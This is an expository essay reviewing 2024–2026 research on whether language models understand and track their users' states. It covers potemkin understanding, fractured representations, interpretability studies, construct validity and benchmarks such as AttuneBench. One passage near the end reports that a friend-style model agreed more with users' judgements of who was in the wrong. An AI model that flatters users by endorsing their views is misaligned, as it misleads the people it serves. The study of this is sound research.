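Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating plans that the clues so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating plan, yet it scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The other models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 110B, scored between 0.08 and 0.53 on compression. All of these models are several generations old as of December 2026.

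These low compression scores are weaker evidence than the Manhattan map because the scoring is strict. The researchers gave a model two sets of clues that allow the same seating plans and asked after each set whether up to five further statements were possible. A single disagreement between the two sets of answers counted as failure. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 85% of the time and its errors are independent. Its two verdicts on a statement agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and all five pairs agree with probability 0.745⁵, or about 0.23. Mistakes at that rate would be enough to produce a score like GPT-4's, even if the model had no deeper confusion about who can sit where.

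### Why an exam for people may not work for models

Exams sample a tiny part of what a student should know, and we trust them anyway. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that this works for people because they misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define the form wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the possible misunderstandings. The paper calls a smallest such set of questions a *keystone*.

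In its notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each valid definition or example and 0 to each invalid one. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is as small as possible and satisfies this condition:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

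The guarantee covers only interpretations in *F*ₕ. If people either understand the haiku correctly or think it has an eight-syllable line, asking for the definition is enough to tell which. A model might answer the same question correctly while holding a third interpretation that no person holds, under which it defines a haiku correctly but often misjudges actual poems. The paper calls this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that supposedly consisted only of façades.

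To find out how common it is, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. When a model got a definition right, they tested whether it could recognise examples of the concept, produce one under set constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these later answers that are wrong. For recognition, where guessing is right half the time, they double it:

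potemkin rate for recognition = 2 × (share of wrong answers, given a correct definition)

The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Their potemkin rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. For recognition, the rate is the share of wrong answers doubled, so that guessing would give a rate of 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

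A model might have a wrong but consistent idea of a concept, or it might apply conflicting ideas at different times. To tell these apart, the researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its own text was an example. They again doubled the share of mismatches to get a score. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so both often contradicted themselves. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored only 0.03 and 0.04.

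But DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at using the concepts. Its potemkin rates were 0.47 for recognising, 0.39 for producing and 0.52 for editing, compared with 0.57, 0.38 and 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3. A model's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. These results don't show how current models would perform, since the main test used models from 2024 and early 2025, including Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

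The bigger dispute is about how much of the potemkin rate reflects misunderstanding. Some of the tasks require more than understanding the concept. To show that it could produce an example of a psychological bias, a model had to write a text that showed two named biases and avoided a third. To test whether models could recognize biases, the researchers used Reddit posts and took the majority opinion of three psychologists as the right answer, so some "errors" may be cases on which experts disagree. The paper gives examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but it doesn't report how often people who can define these concepts fail the same tasks. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the gap between defining a concept and using it is specific to models.

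Mancoridis and colleagues also tested a longer keystone that added correctly classified examples, since one could object that a good teacher would ask for more than a definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples.

Their other measurement is harder to interpret. For each question a model had answered correctly on MMLU, a broad exam, they had it write and answer five related questions and then grade its answers. They also had it produce slightly wrong answers to grade, so that a model that approved everything wouldn't score well. The paper presents the average potemkin rate of 0.62 as a lower bound, on the grounds that a conflict between a model's answer and its grade means at least one is wrong, and the grader misses some mistakes. But 0.62 is again a doubled figure. Conflicts occurred in about 31% of cases, and only that number can serve as a minimum for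 how often something went wrong.

The framework also applies to a model's account of its user. If a friend can tell you that the woman dreaded an offer, your experience with people makes you fairly sure that the friend won't console her when the firm turns her down. An experimenter has to measure whether a model's state report supports the same prediction about the model.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

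In both of these studies, a wider behavioural test exposes the fault. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose outputs match but whose internal organisation differs sharply. Each network takes the position of a point in a picture and returns its colour. Running it on every point produces an image that shows its response to every input it can receive. The researchers used the same procedure to draw what each unit inside the network contributes.

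One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. They saw 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, which the software created by randomly changing the parents' networks. The line of descent produced a symmetrical shape early on, then a rough face, and eventually a skull, though nobody was aiming for one. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layout with random connection strengths, or *weights*. They trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, until its image looked identical to the first network's skull.

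In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves don't match until the final layer, and the units before it show irregular patches that barely resemble a skull. The researchers also redrew the image while varying one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the changes distort the picture without producing a recognisable variation.

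Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. They hypothesise that standard training towards a fixed goal tends to produce this organisation, perhaps in large language models too. In the job example, a fractured model might have one mechanism for recognising relief at losing an unwanted job and another for an unwanted flat. It could then respond correctly about the job but wrongly offer condolences about the flat.

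Something like this happened in GPT-3. Given three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it counted nine things in each of three trials. Given three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it counted ten animals each time. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, and Kumar and colleagues say they don't know why. Its training may have unified the different ways of counting, or merely covered more cases.

GPT-4o showed a similar split in April 2025, when it correctly replaced every other number in a list but failed to replace every other word in a sentence. Unlike the number task, though, the sentence task conflicts with grammar. Changing "I" to "you" makes "am" ungrammatical, so following the instruction exactly means writing bad English.

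Othello provides more direct evidence. Kumar and colleagues recount an analysis of a model trained on synthetic games, the kind of model that scored so well on the compression and distinction metrics. The model had learned many narrow rules, including one that applies only when a piece has just landed on square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. Outputs can therefore be almost perfectly consistent even when the model has no general internal version of the rules.

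The skull is a toy case, as the researchers say, and a network that draws one picture is very different from a language model. A more technical objection is that the trained network might be just as orderly when viewed through combinations of units instead of single ones. Kumar and colleagues tried this and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways, and the trained network's skull still lost its structure. The comparison is also uneven. Picbreeder visitors had spent many generations choosing images whose descendants looked interesting, which in effect selected their network for useful variation, while the other network only had to match a picture.

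The difference doesn't matter to someone who only looks at the picture, but Kumar and colleagues argue that it matters when a network has to learn something new or deal with situations that its training data barely covered, because it can't build on a regularity it doesn't represent. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues on theoretical grounds that training for predictive accuracy systematically produces fractured representations, but leaves experiments to later work. Kumar and colleagues suggest an experiment that would address the main doubt about their own result, which is to train a single network on two skulls, then four, then eight and more. If symmetry began to appear in the early layers, more data would have repaired the organisation. They fear instead that the drawings would keep improving while the internal representation became more fractured.

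## The case that understanding is several separate abilities

In both arguments so far, understanding is a single thing that good outputs either show or don't show. On a third view, the word covers several abilities, and a model can have some without the others. If so, "Does the model understand?" has no single answer, and no single score could settle it.

A person who can explain a disease can usually also predict its course. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a language model may do these two things by unrelated means, so it is unsafe to infer one ability from the other. They think this matters in practice because a doctor who knows that a model scores 95% on a diagnosis benchmark must still decide whether to trust it about an unusual patient. The model's record on similar cases would help, but the doctor would already need to know the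 diagnosis to tell which cases are similar.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal evidence. A *feature* is a direction in a model's activations that represents something, and a *circuit* is a set of components that carry out a procedure together. The examples in the table come from the job conversation.

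| Tier | What the model connects | Example | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | "They turned me down" and "I didn't get it" both report a rejection | A feature that responds to all of them and affects the output |
| State of the world | Facts about a situation, including how it changes | This woman is relieved, until her own employer closes | Probes that read the state, and interventions that make the output fit an altered state |
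| Principled | Many facts under one rule | How people take a rejection depends on what they wanted, for flats as well as jobs | A circuit that works on new cases, found by switching off parts of the network |

At the conceptual tier, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it activated most strongly only when the bridge was present. To check that the feature affected the model's output and wasn't just a by-product, the researchers set its activation to ten times its normal maximum. When they then asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

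The main example of tracking a changing state is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves. One move can flip several discs, so a square's colour may change many times during a game. Simple probes for "black" and "white" did badly, but probes for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, identified almost every square correctly. When researchers altered the activations to flip a disc, the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board. The model seemed to rely less on this internal board in the last moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were enough by then.

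The evidence for principled understanding comes from a network that learned addition with a modulus of 113. Totals start again from 0 on reaching 113, so 55 + 71 makes 13. The network soon got every training example right but did poorly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. It had learned a circuit that treats numbers as angles and adds them by turning round a circle. At various points in training, the researchers tested the network with only this circuit switched off, and then with everything except the circuit switched off. They found that the circuit had formed before accuracy on new sums peaked, so for a while the network had a general method that its test score didn't show. Accuracy peaked only as training removed the memorised answers.

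These are narrow achievements. Freiesleben (2026) points out in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers have mostly found mechanisms for things like landmarks and arithmetic, not for anything as broad as reasoning. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a medical example that is closer to tracking a user's hidden state. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked what else to check for, Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The prompt named no disease, but features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active as the model produced its answer. When researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. This shows how the model handled one prompt, and it might handle other patients differently.

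### Several mechanisms behind one answer

Beckmann and Queloz also argue that models run many different mechanisms in parallel, from rote memory to general procedures. When a Claude 3.5 model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the total is about 92 and another computes that it ends in 5, which together give 95. Mechanisms can also compete. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logic of syllogisms correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the content outweighed it. As a result, the model they studied was less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one that all apples are fruits.

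Queloz and Beckmann compare a model to a jury whose members are replaced every morning and work from the notes left on the table. Some notes are expert and others are mistaken. Nobody presides, but the jury still delivers one verdict, and we can't tell from a good verdict which jurors produced it.

A model can have several mechanisms for the same task, which also makes interventions harder to interpret. If a reply stays the same after an experimenter switches off one mechanism, the model may still have been using it. When GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the name "Mary", several components can copy the name from earlier in the text, and if an experimenter suppresses one, others take over. Researchers also searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, penalizing the reuse of connections, and found several sets with little overlap.

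### What a test score measures

Most people who choose a model can't inspect its activations and must rely on scores. Psychologists face a similar problem with people. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls an attribute inferred from test performance, such as proneness to anxiety, a *construct*. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that it measures the construct it claims to measure. To establish this, a researcher needs a theory of how the construct relates to other things, which Cronbach and Meehl call a *nomological network* (a network of laws), and must check that the scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts.

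In their example, scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. In further studies, X correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results fit anxiety and make ambition unlikely.

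Correlations can also set rough limits on how much of a score reflects the ability being measured. Cronbach and Meehl do this for creativity, and the same numbers work for state tracking. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If we define tracking as independent of fluency, and scores on a tracking benchmark correlate at 0.40 with fluency across models, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with tracking. If the benchmark also correlates at 0.60 with another measure of tracking, we can attribute at least 0.60² = 36% to tracking, though only tentatively, because something else might influence both measures. The share due to tracking would then be between 36% and 84%.

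### What else could have risen

Suppose a model's score for supportive conversation rises from 60 to 75. Its tracking may have improved, but so may any of the following:

- *Knowledge.* The model may know more about job applications and family firms, or it may have met the test questions in training. A gain from memorised questions should vanish on newly written ones.
- *Fluency.* Its replies may simply read better. In that case, the gain should remain when we delete the early messages that reveal what the user wanted.
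- *Format.* It may follow the required answer format more reliably, so the gain should shrink if we accept answers in any form.
- *Fit to the judge.* Its style may suit the rater, which is often another language model. The gain should then shrink with a different kind of judge.

If the gain comes from better state tracking, however, it should be largest on pairs of conversations that end with the same message but call for different replies. Better use of the state would produce the same pattern, so distinguishing the two explanations requires a separate measure of tracking.

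Cronbach and Meehl describe an early case of this problem. Many studies had defined empathy as a judge's ability to predict someone's questionnaire answers after briefly observing them. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended partly on how the judge saw people in general, so they were not evidence that the judge had read a particular person's cues.

Benchmark format measurably affects how models rank. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, agreement between two benchmarks was better predicted by whether both used a language model as judge than by whether they were described as measuring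 the same thing. Topic and format did not vary independently across the benchmarks, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects.

The agreement between rankings is also evidence against separate abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. If one general ability drives all the scores, dividing understanding into parts may add little. But a common factor can also come from something other than an ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results mostly reflected model size, and that it disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for size separately. Larger models could be better at both replying and tracking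 even if neither ability depends on the other. A more informative test is to change one ability within a single model and see whether the other changes.

### Judging models by human patterns

Freiesleben recommends starting from theories of human abilities, because people will read a word like "reasoning" in its human sense, but accepts that those abilities may relate to each other differently in models. A success that would show understanding in a person may have another cause in a model, as when GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme that it then failed to follow, and a failure that would show incompetence in a person may not mean that the model lacks the ability in question.

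Millière and Rathkopf give an example of such a failure. Language models did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but did worse when the experimenters shuffled the alphabet. One team concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which models of the time did badly without a programming tool. People also have to count, but it hinders them less.

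Unequal test conditions can hide a model's ability. People outperformed models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. Models did as well as people or better when the prompt included a few examples. Limited computation can also hide an ability. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. When it was asked what was too big if glow sticks wouldn't fit into mason jars, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

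An unfamiliar method also doesn't show that an ability is missing. The network that adds by rotating around a circle gets new sums right, even though people don't add that way. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a method should be judged by how general and flexible it is, not by whether it resembles ours. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related double standard, in which critics excuse people's mistakes as performance errors but expect near-perfect accuracy from a model.

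### Whether the claim can be tested

One objection to these distinctions is that they make claims about understanding impossible to refute. A model's defenders can credit one ability when it does well and blame another ability, or a distracting feature of the test, when it does badly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes a similar worry about theories of human language. Linguists who attribute people's errors to processing limits need independent evidence of those limits but rarely provide it.

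Cronbach and Meehl answered this kind of objection by requiring that a claim about a construct lead by explicit steps to something observable, and that researchers give it up if results are repeatedly negative. After a failed prediction, a researcher may split a concept in two, but must then test the new version on fresh data.

Each part of understanding can meet this standard. Suppose a model consoles the woman who dreaded a job offer. If it has lost track of what she wanted, a probe for her wish should fail, and adding "she did not want this job" to the prompt should improve the reply. If it has the information but doesn't use it, the probe should succeed and the added sentence should help less. The sentence might also help by drawing attention to something the model already represents, so an experimenter needs both results. The reply to the objection works only if researchers state these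 predictions in advance. An ability they add to the list afterwards to explain one failure has no support until it correctly predicts something else.

### Four disputed questions

The three views lead to different expectations on four questions that experiments can address:

1. *Do reply quality and tracking vary together?* On the behavioural view they should, wherever the right reply depends on the user's state. Those who think that good performance can hide a poor internal model expect some replies to improve without better tracking. If the abilities are separate, the link may be strong for one task and absent for another.
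2. *Does a model use the state it reports?* For Dennett, a belief should help predict what a system does, so a correct report with no effect on later replies is weak evidence of belief. Mancoridis and colleagues' results suggest that correct statements often fail to carry over into use. On the separate-abilities view, literal and functional theory of mind may rely on different mechanisms.
3. *Does a wrong output mean that the state is missing?* A behaviourist would take errors across many situations as evidence that it is. If a model's internal account is fractured, the state may be available in some conversations and missing in others that differ only in wording or topic. If several mechanisms compete, the model may have the right state and still produce the wrong reply.
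4. *Does training one ability improve the other?* If good replies require tracking, training for better replies should improve it. If training can add narrow rules instead, replies may improve while tracking stays poor. If the abilities are separate, gains should carry over only where they share mechanisms.

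## Whether better replies come with better readings of the user

If a model needs a correct account of its user to reply well, models that write better replies should also read their users better, at least where the right reply depends on the user's state. Testing this requires knowing what real users felt and wanted, and the users themselves are the best available source. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) paid 11 adults in the United States to talk with chat models and label their own feelings turn by turn.

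### Scoring 200 real conversations

In each conversation, a participant discussed a random topic from a list of 50, such as debt, siblings or breakups, with one of eight older models, without knowing which. The conversations lasted 5 to 11 exchanges. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, the project's introduction, quotes a participant with an anxiety diagnosis who had started dating their partner young and was scared after reading that such couples divorce more often.

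The participants labelled three things:

- *Emotions.* They could tag any turn with words from a list of 20, such as "nervous", "ashamed" or "proud", and rate the intensity of each from 1 to 7.
- *Behaviour.* They answered yes/no questions about each reply, such as whether it tried to guide them. They answered each question twice, once for what the reply did and once for what they would have wanted.
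- *Preference.* They compared three replies: the original, a second one that the model wrote after seeing their answers about behaviour, and one they wrote themselves.

Lubrano and colleagues then ran 11 newer models on all 200 conversations, one turn at a time. At each turn, a model first drafted its own reply without seeing the original reply. It then predicted the participant's emotion words, their answers to the yes/no questions, and how they would rank the three replies. One model, Mistral Large, rated every draft from 1 to 7 for overall quality, emotional fit, helpfulness and tone.

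The score for emotions is an *F1 score*:

F1 = 2 × correct words / (words predicted + words the participant chose)

If a participant chose "nervous" and "ashamed" and the model predicted "nervous", "upset" and "afraid", the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. A second version of the score gives partial credit for similar feelings, based on how pleasant and how energetic each one is, so "scared" counts as nearly right when the participant chose "afraid". The behaviour score is the share of answers that match the participant's. The preference score is the share of reply pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the participant, so guessing gives 50%.

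| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions, exact words | 0.106 (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 0.141 (GPT-5.5) |
| Emotions, partial credit | 0.227 (Mistral Large) | 0.278 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| What the reply did | 83.2% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 86.2% (Mistral Large) |
| What the participant wanted | 76.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 82.7% (Mistral Large) |
| Preferred reply | 45.0% (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 64.6% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
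| Quality of the model's own draft | 0.691 (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 0.844 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Newer models have overtaken all of these. The predictions about emotions and wishes are state reports. A model can use the state when it writes the draft, but the draft's rating measures output quality, and a kind, generic draft might get a high rating.

### Models that lead on one measure and trail on another

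Each of the 11 models handled 200 conversations, giving 2,200 sets of scores. Across these, draft quality correlated at 0.09 with the exact emotion score, 0.12 with the partial-credit version, 0.23 with judging what a reply did, 0.20 with judging what the participant wanted, and 0.12 with predicting the preferred reply. The highest correlation, 0.248, was with an overall score that combines the predictions and leaves out the drafts. The quality of a model's drafts in a conversation was therefore a weak predictor of how well it read the participant.

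The models also rank differently on different measures. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which reply a participant preferred but the worst at saying what the participant wanted a reply to do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the best-rated drafts but ranked tenth of 11 on emotions when answers could earn partial credit. Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the worst-rated drafts but best predicted participants' ratings of the original model's emotional skills. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?* presents Qwen as a model that understands a conversation but struggles to express that understanding. That is possible, but a model could also predict ratings well by guessing the ratings most people give.

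The same problem affects the question of what participants wanted. Almost everyone wants a reply with a suitable tone, and few people want advice they have already heard. A model that gives the same sensible answer to each question for every user will get many of them right. AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* puts chance at about 50%, but this fixed strategy could score much higher. Preference prediction has another weakness: one of the three replies was the participant's own, so a model might score well by spotting the reply that a person wrote.

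Every model did poorly at reading emotions, and their scores hardly differed. The choice of model explained 0.3% of the variation in exact emotion scores but 30% of the variation in draft quality, so differences in this emotion score can't explain much of the difference in draft quality between models. But the score may considerably understate how well models recognize a user's feelings. Three people who tried the same task on seven of the conversations scored only 0.168 to 0.192. Even a reader who can see that someone is upset will find it hard to guess which of 20 overlapping words that person picked.

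Emotion scores were lower still for participants with a mental health diagnosis. With partial credit, they averaged 0.202, compared with 0.310 for participants without a diagnosis, and all 11 models showed the gap. Yet the models judged what a reply had done more accurately for participants with anxiety or depression than for those with no diagnosis (87.8% against 83.7%). Similarly, emotion scores were lower in conversations that worsened people's mood than in those that improved it (0.195 against 0.287), but predictions of the preferred reply were slightly better (55.8% against 53.2%).

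The diagnosis gap comes from comparing five people with a diagnosis to six without. Each participant contributed between 2 and 50 conversations, and three of them supplied 128 of the 200 conversations. If one or two people with a diagnosis used the emotion words in an unusual way, every model would misread them, which would look like a consistent gap. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the word list may suit these participants less well.

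### How noise weakens a correlation

A weak correlation between two scores can also come from poor measurement. Suppose each score is the sum of a true value and random noise. A measure's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from the true values. Noise makes the scores more spread out without making them move together, so it shrinks the correlation. If the noise in one measure has nothing to do with the noise in the other, the true correlation is

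r_true = r_observed / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

In an invented example, two measures correlate at 0.20 and have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. The true correlation is 0.20 / √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.45, so a link that looked negligible is actually moderate.

The participants' labels are noisy. One of the three people who tried the models' task had also been a participant, and one of the seven conversations was their own. Weeks later, this person matched 80.5% of their original answers about what they had wanted but only 60% of their original comparisons between replies, and gave a different rating of how well the model had met their needs. This is a single case, but it suggests that even someone who understood a participant perfectly would match well under 100% of their labels.

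Correcting for the reliabilities in the invented example would raise the observed correlation between draft quality and emotions, scored with partial credit, from 0.12 to 0.27. For the true correlation to be 0.8, both measures would have to be extremely noisy, with reliabilities of about 0.15. Lubrano and colleagues don't report reliabilities for these scores, so a moderate link remains possible.

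The formula corrects only for random error. If Mistral Large consistently favours a certain style, its ratings will be reliable, because it will give the same ones when asked again, but they won't measure what they should. The developers warn on the leaderboard that it may also favour its own drafts, though it placed them only eighth. Its ratings can also be far out of line with how well a model reads the user. In 25 conversations, Lubrano and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 the participant's psychological profile and starting mood. It predicted the preferred reply 69.5% of the time, the best result of any model under any conditions, yet its draft rating fell to 0.506, from 0.833 on the full set. The researchers suspect that something about the format of the drafts lowered the judge's ratings.

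Differences in difficulty between conversations can also make a link look stronger than it is. Every model scored 8 to 14 points lower overall on the harder half of the conversations. If a confusing conversation lowers both the draft rating and the emotion score, the two will correlate across conversations even if no model is better than another at both.

Averaging each model's scores over 200 conversations removes much of the random noise and most of the effect of difficulty. It also comes closer to showing what a developer would want to know, whether the model with better replies also reads users better. The right-hand column below gives the correlations between the models' rankings, calculated from Lubrano and colleagues' published averages.

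| Draft quality compared with | Across 2,200 conversations | Across 11 model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions, exact words | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Emotions, partial credit | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| What the reply did | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| What the participant wanted | 0.20 | −0.34 |
| Preferred reply | 0.12 | 0.56 |

With only 11 models, a correlation between rankings has to exceed about 0.62 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only the correlation with exact emotion words exceeds that, and it is unreliable because ten of the 11 models scored between 0.133 and 0.141 on that measure, too close together to rank reliably, and the partial-credit version of the same score correlates in the opposite direction. The correlation for preferred replies may reflect a real link, since a model that can recognise a good reply could use the same skill to write one. The averages don't support the claim that models with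 better drafts read their users better, but there are too few models to rule it out.

An earlier test gave a very different result. Paech (2023) had models predict how strongly characters in a written dialogue would feel certain emotions, and their scores correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam. The models ranged widely in ability, and the strongest were probably better at nearly everything. In the 2026 study, the overall scores of the 11 models fell within about four points on a 100-point scale, so differences in general ability were less able to produce a correlation. The tasks also differed, because a character in a written scene has no feelings beyond what the text implies.

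Using human judges instead of Mistral Large might not settle the question either. As *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) recounts, people reliably rate language models' replies as more empathic than those written by humans, yet the models' replies tend to follow templates. A template can please many users because it fits whatever they feel. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared a model in the style of a friend with one in the style of a therapist. Both styles made replies more soothing, but the friend also agreed more with users' judgements of their situation and of who was in the wrong. Ordinary raters found the two styles about equally helpful, and a majority vote among them caught only 60% of the cases where experts had confirmed that a reply endorsed the user's judgement. Whether a user needed agreement or a different view is part of the user's state, but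 the ratings depended little on which one the user got.

### Writing the user's next message

A model that follows a conversation should be able to predict roughly what the user might say next. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested this by having models answer a question and then continue the text in the user's role, with no instruction about what to write. They counted the continuation as a *grounded follow-up* if it reacted to something specific in the conversation. For example, after an answer about travelling at close to the speed of light, Qwen3.5-9B wrote a user message asking where the assistant had found a distance that the question didn't give.

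They tested 11 open models, including eight sizes of Qwen3.5, on maths, science and instruction-following questions. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged the follow-ups and agreed with human reviewers 90.5% of the time. The main results use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always adds the most probable next piece of text. The researchers also sampled at various *temperatures*. A higher temperature gives less probable continuations a better chance, and at 1.0 the model draws each one with the probability it assigns to it. These are the results for Qwen3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

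| Parameters | Correct answers | Grounded follow-ups, greedy | Grounded follow-ups, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| 2 billion | 62.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| 4 billion | 86.5% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| 9 billion | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 27 billion | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| 35 billion | 95.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| 122 billion | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| 397 billion | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |

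Accuracy more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while the rate of follow-ups under greedy decoding stays at or near zero. Sampling produces many more follow-ups, so the models can write them but usually give other text a higher probability. The rate under sampling doesn't rise steadily with size either. The smallest model produces more follow-ups than five of the six models between 2 and 122 billion parameters.

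Each model family failed differently. The Qwen models repeated the user's original question in 78.5% of cases. OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models mostly continued in the assistant's role, restating or checking the answer. GLM-4.7 often wrote a plan for the answer.

Shekkizhar and colleagues then altered the assistant's answer to see whether the next user message would reflect the change. When they cut off at least the last quarter of each maths answer, grounded follow-ups rose from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7, which wrote messages such as "Complete your answer", and from 0% to 24.2% for the larger gpt-oss model. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at zero. In another test, they added a question such as "What do you think?" to the end of the answer. After one poem, GLM-4.7 wrote a user message that praised the poem but pointed out that the request had been for at least 350 words. The model had the information needed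 to notice the fault but didn't mention it without a cue. Across the whole set, the added question raised the rate from 1.3% to 25.7% for the larger gpt-oss model but hardly changed it for GLM-4.7.

One objection is that developers train these models to write the assistant's side. If the training examples mostly contain one question and one answer, the most likely text in the user's role is a fresh question, regardless of what the model could work out about the user. Shekkizhar and colleagues accept that training is part of the cause, and they found in a preliminary experiment that training on longer conversations raises the rate. They argue that the conversation format can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen models that share a format had rates from 0% to 13.1% on the hardest science questions. They make claims only about what the models write, not about what the models represent internally.

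*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes a model of only 8 billion parameters, trained specifically to write user messages, that imitated users better than assistant models did. Assistant models playing the user tend to be too cooperative and too tidy. Writing like a user therefore seems to depend heavily on specific training, and a model may lack this skill but still track well what its user wants.

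The comparison with maths is also a weak test of the behavioural view. The answer to a school maths problem doesn't depend on what the user feels or wants beyond the answer, so a model that solves more problems needn't be better at following its users. A user who has just received a correct answer may have nothing to say about it and might well paste in the next problem, which the researchers would count as a failure. A user is less likely to repeat the same problem word for word, as the Qwen models usually did.

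### Months of messages to a companion

Neither study covers the long conversations in which an account of the user would matter most. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) released 27,218 messages that ten people exchanged with an AI companion over 36 to 120 days. A model had reworded every message to protect the users' privacy. Two people account for 73% of the messages, so the results reflect these two relationships more than they reflect companion users in general.

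In a random sample of the users' messages, only 3.4% depended on anything from outside the current thread. For those that did, the median distance to the furthest message they depended on was 2,157 messages. Models were bad at identifying such cases. Behnam and colleagues showed a model each message with the three before it and asked whether the reply needed something from further back. The model ranked a message that did above one that didn't about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. It identified 6 of the 40 messages that needed earlier context and wrongly flagged 40 others.

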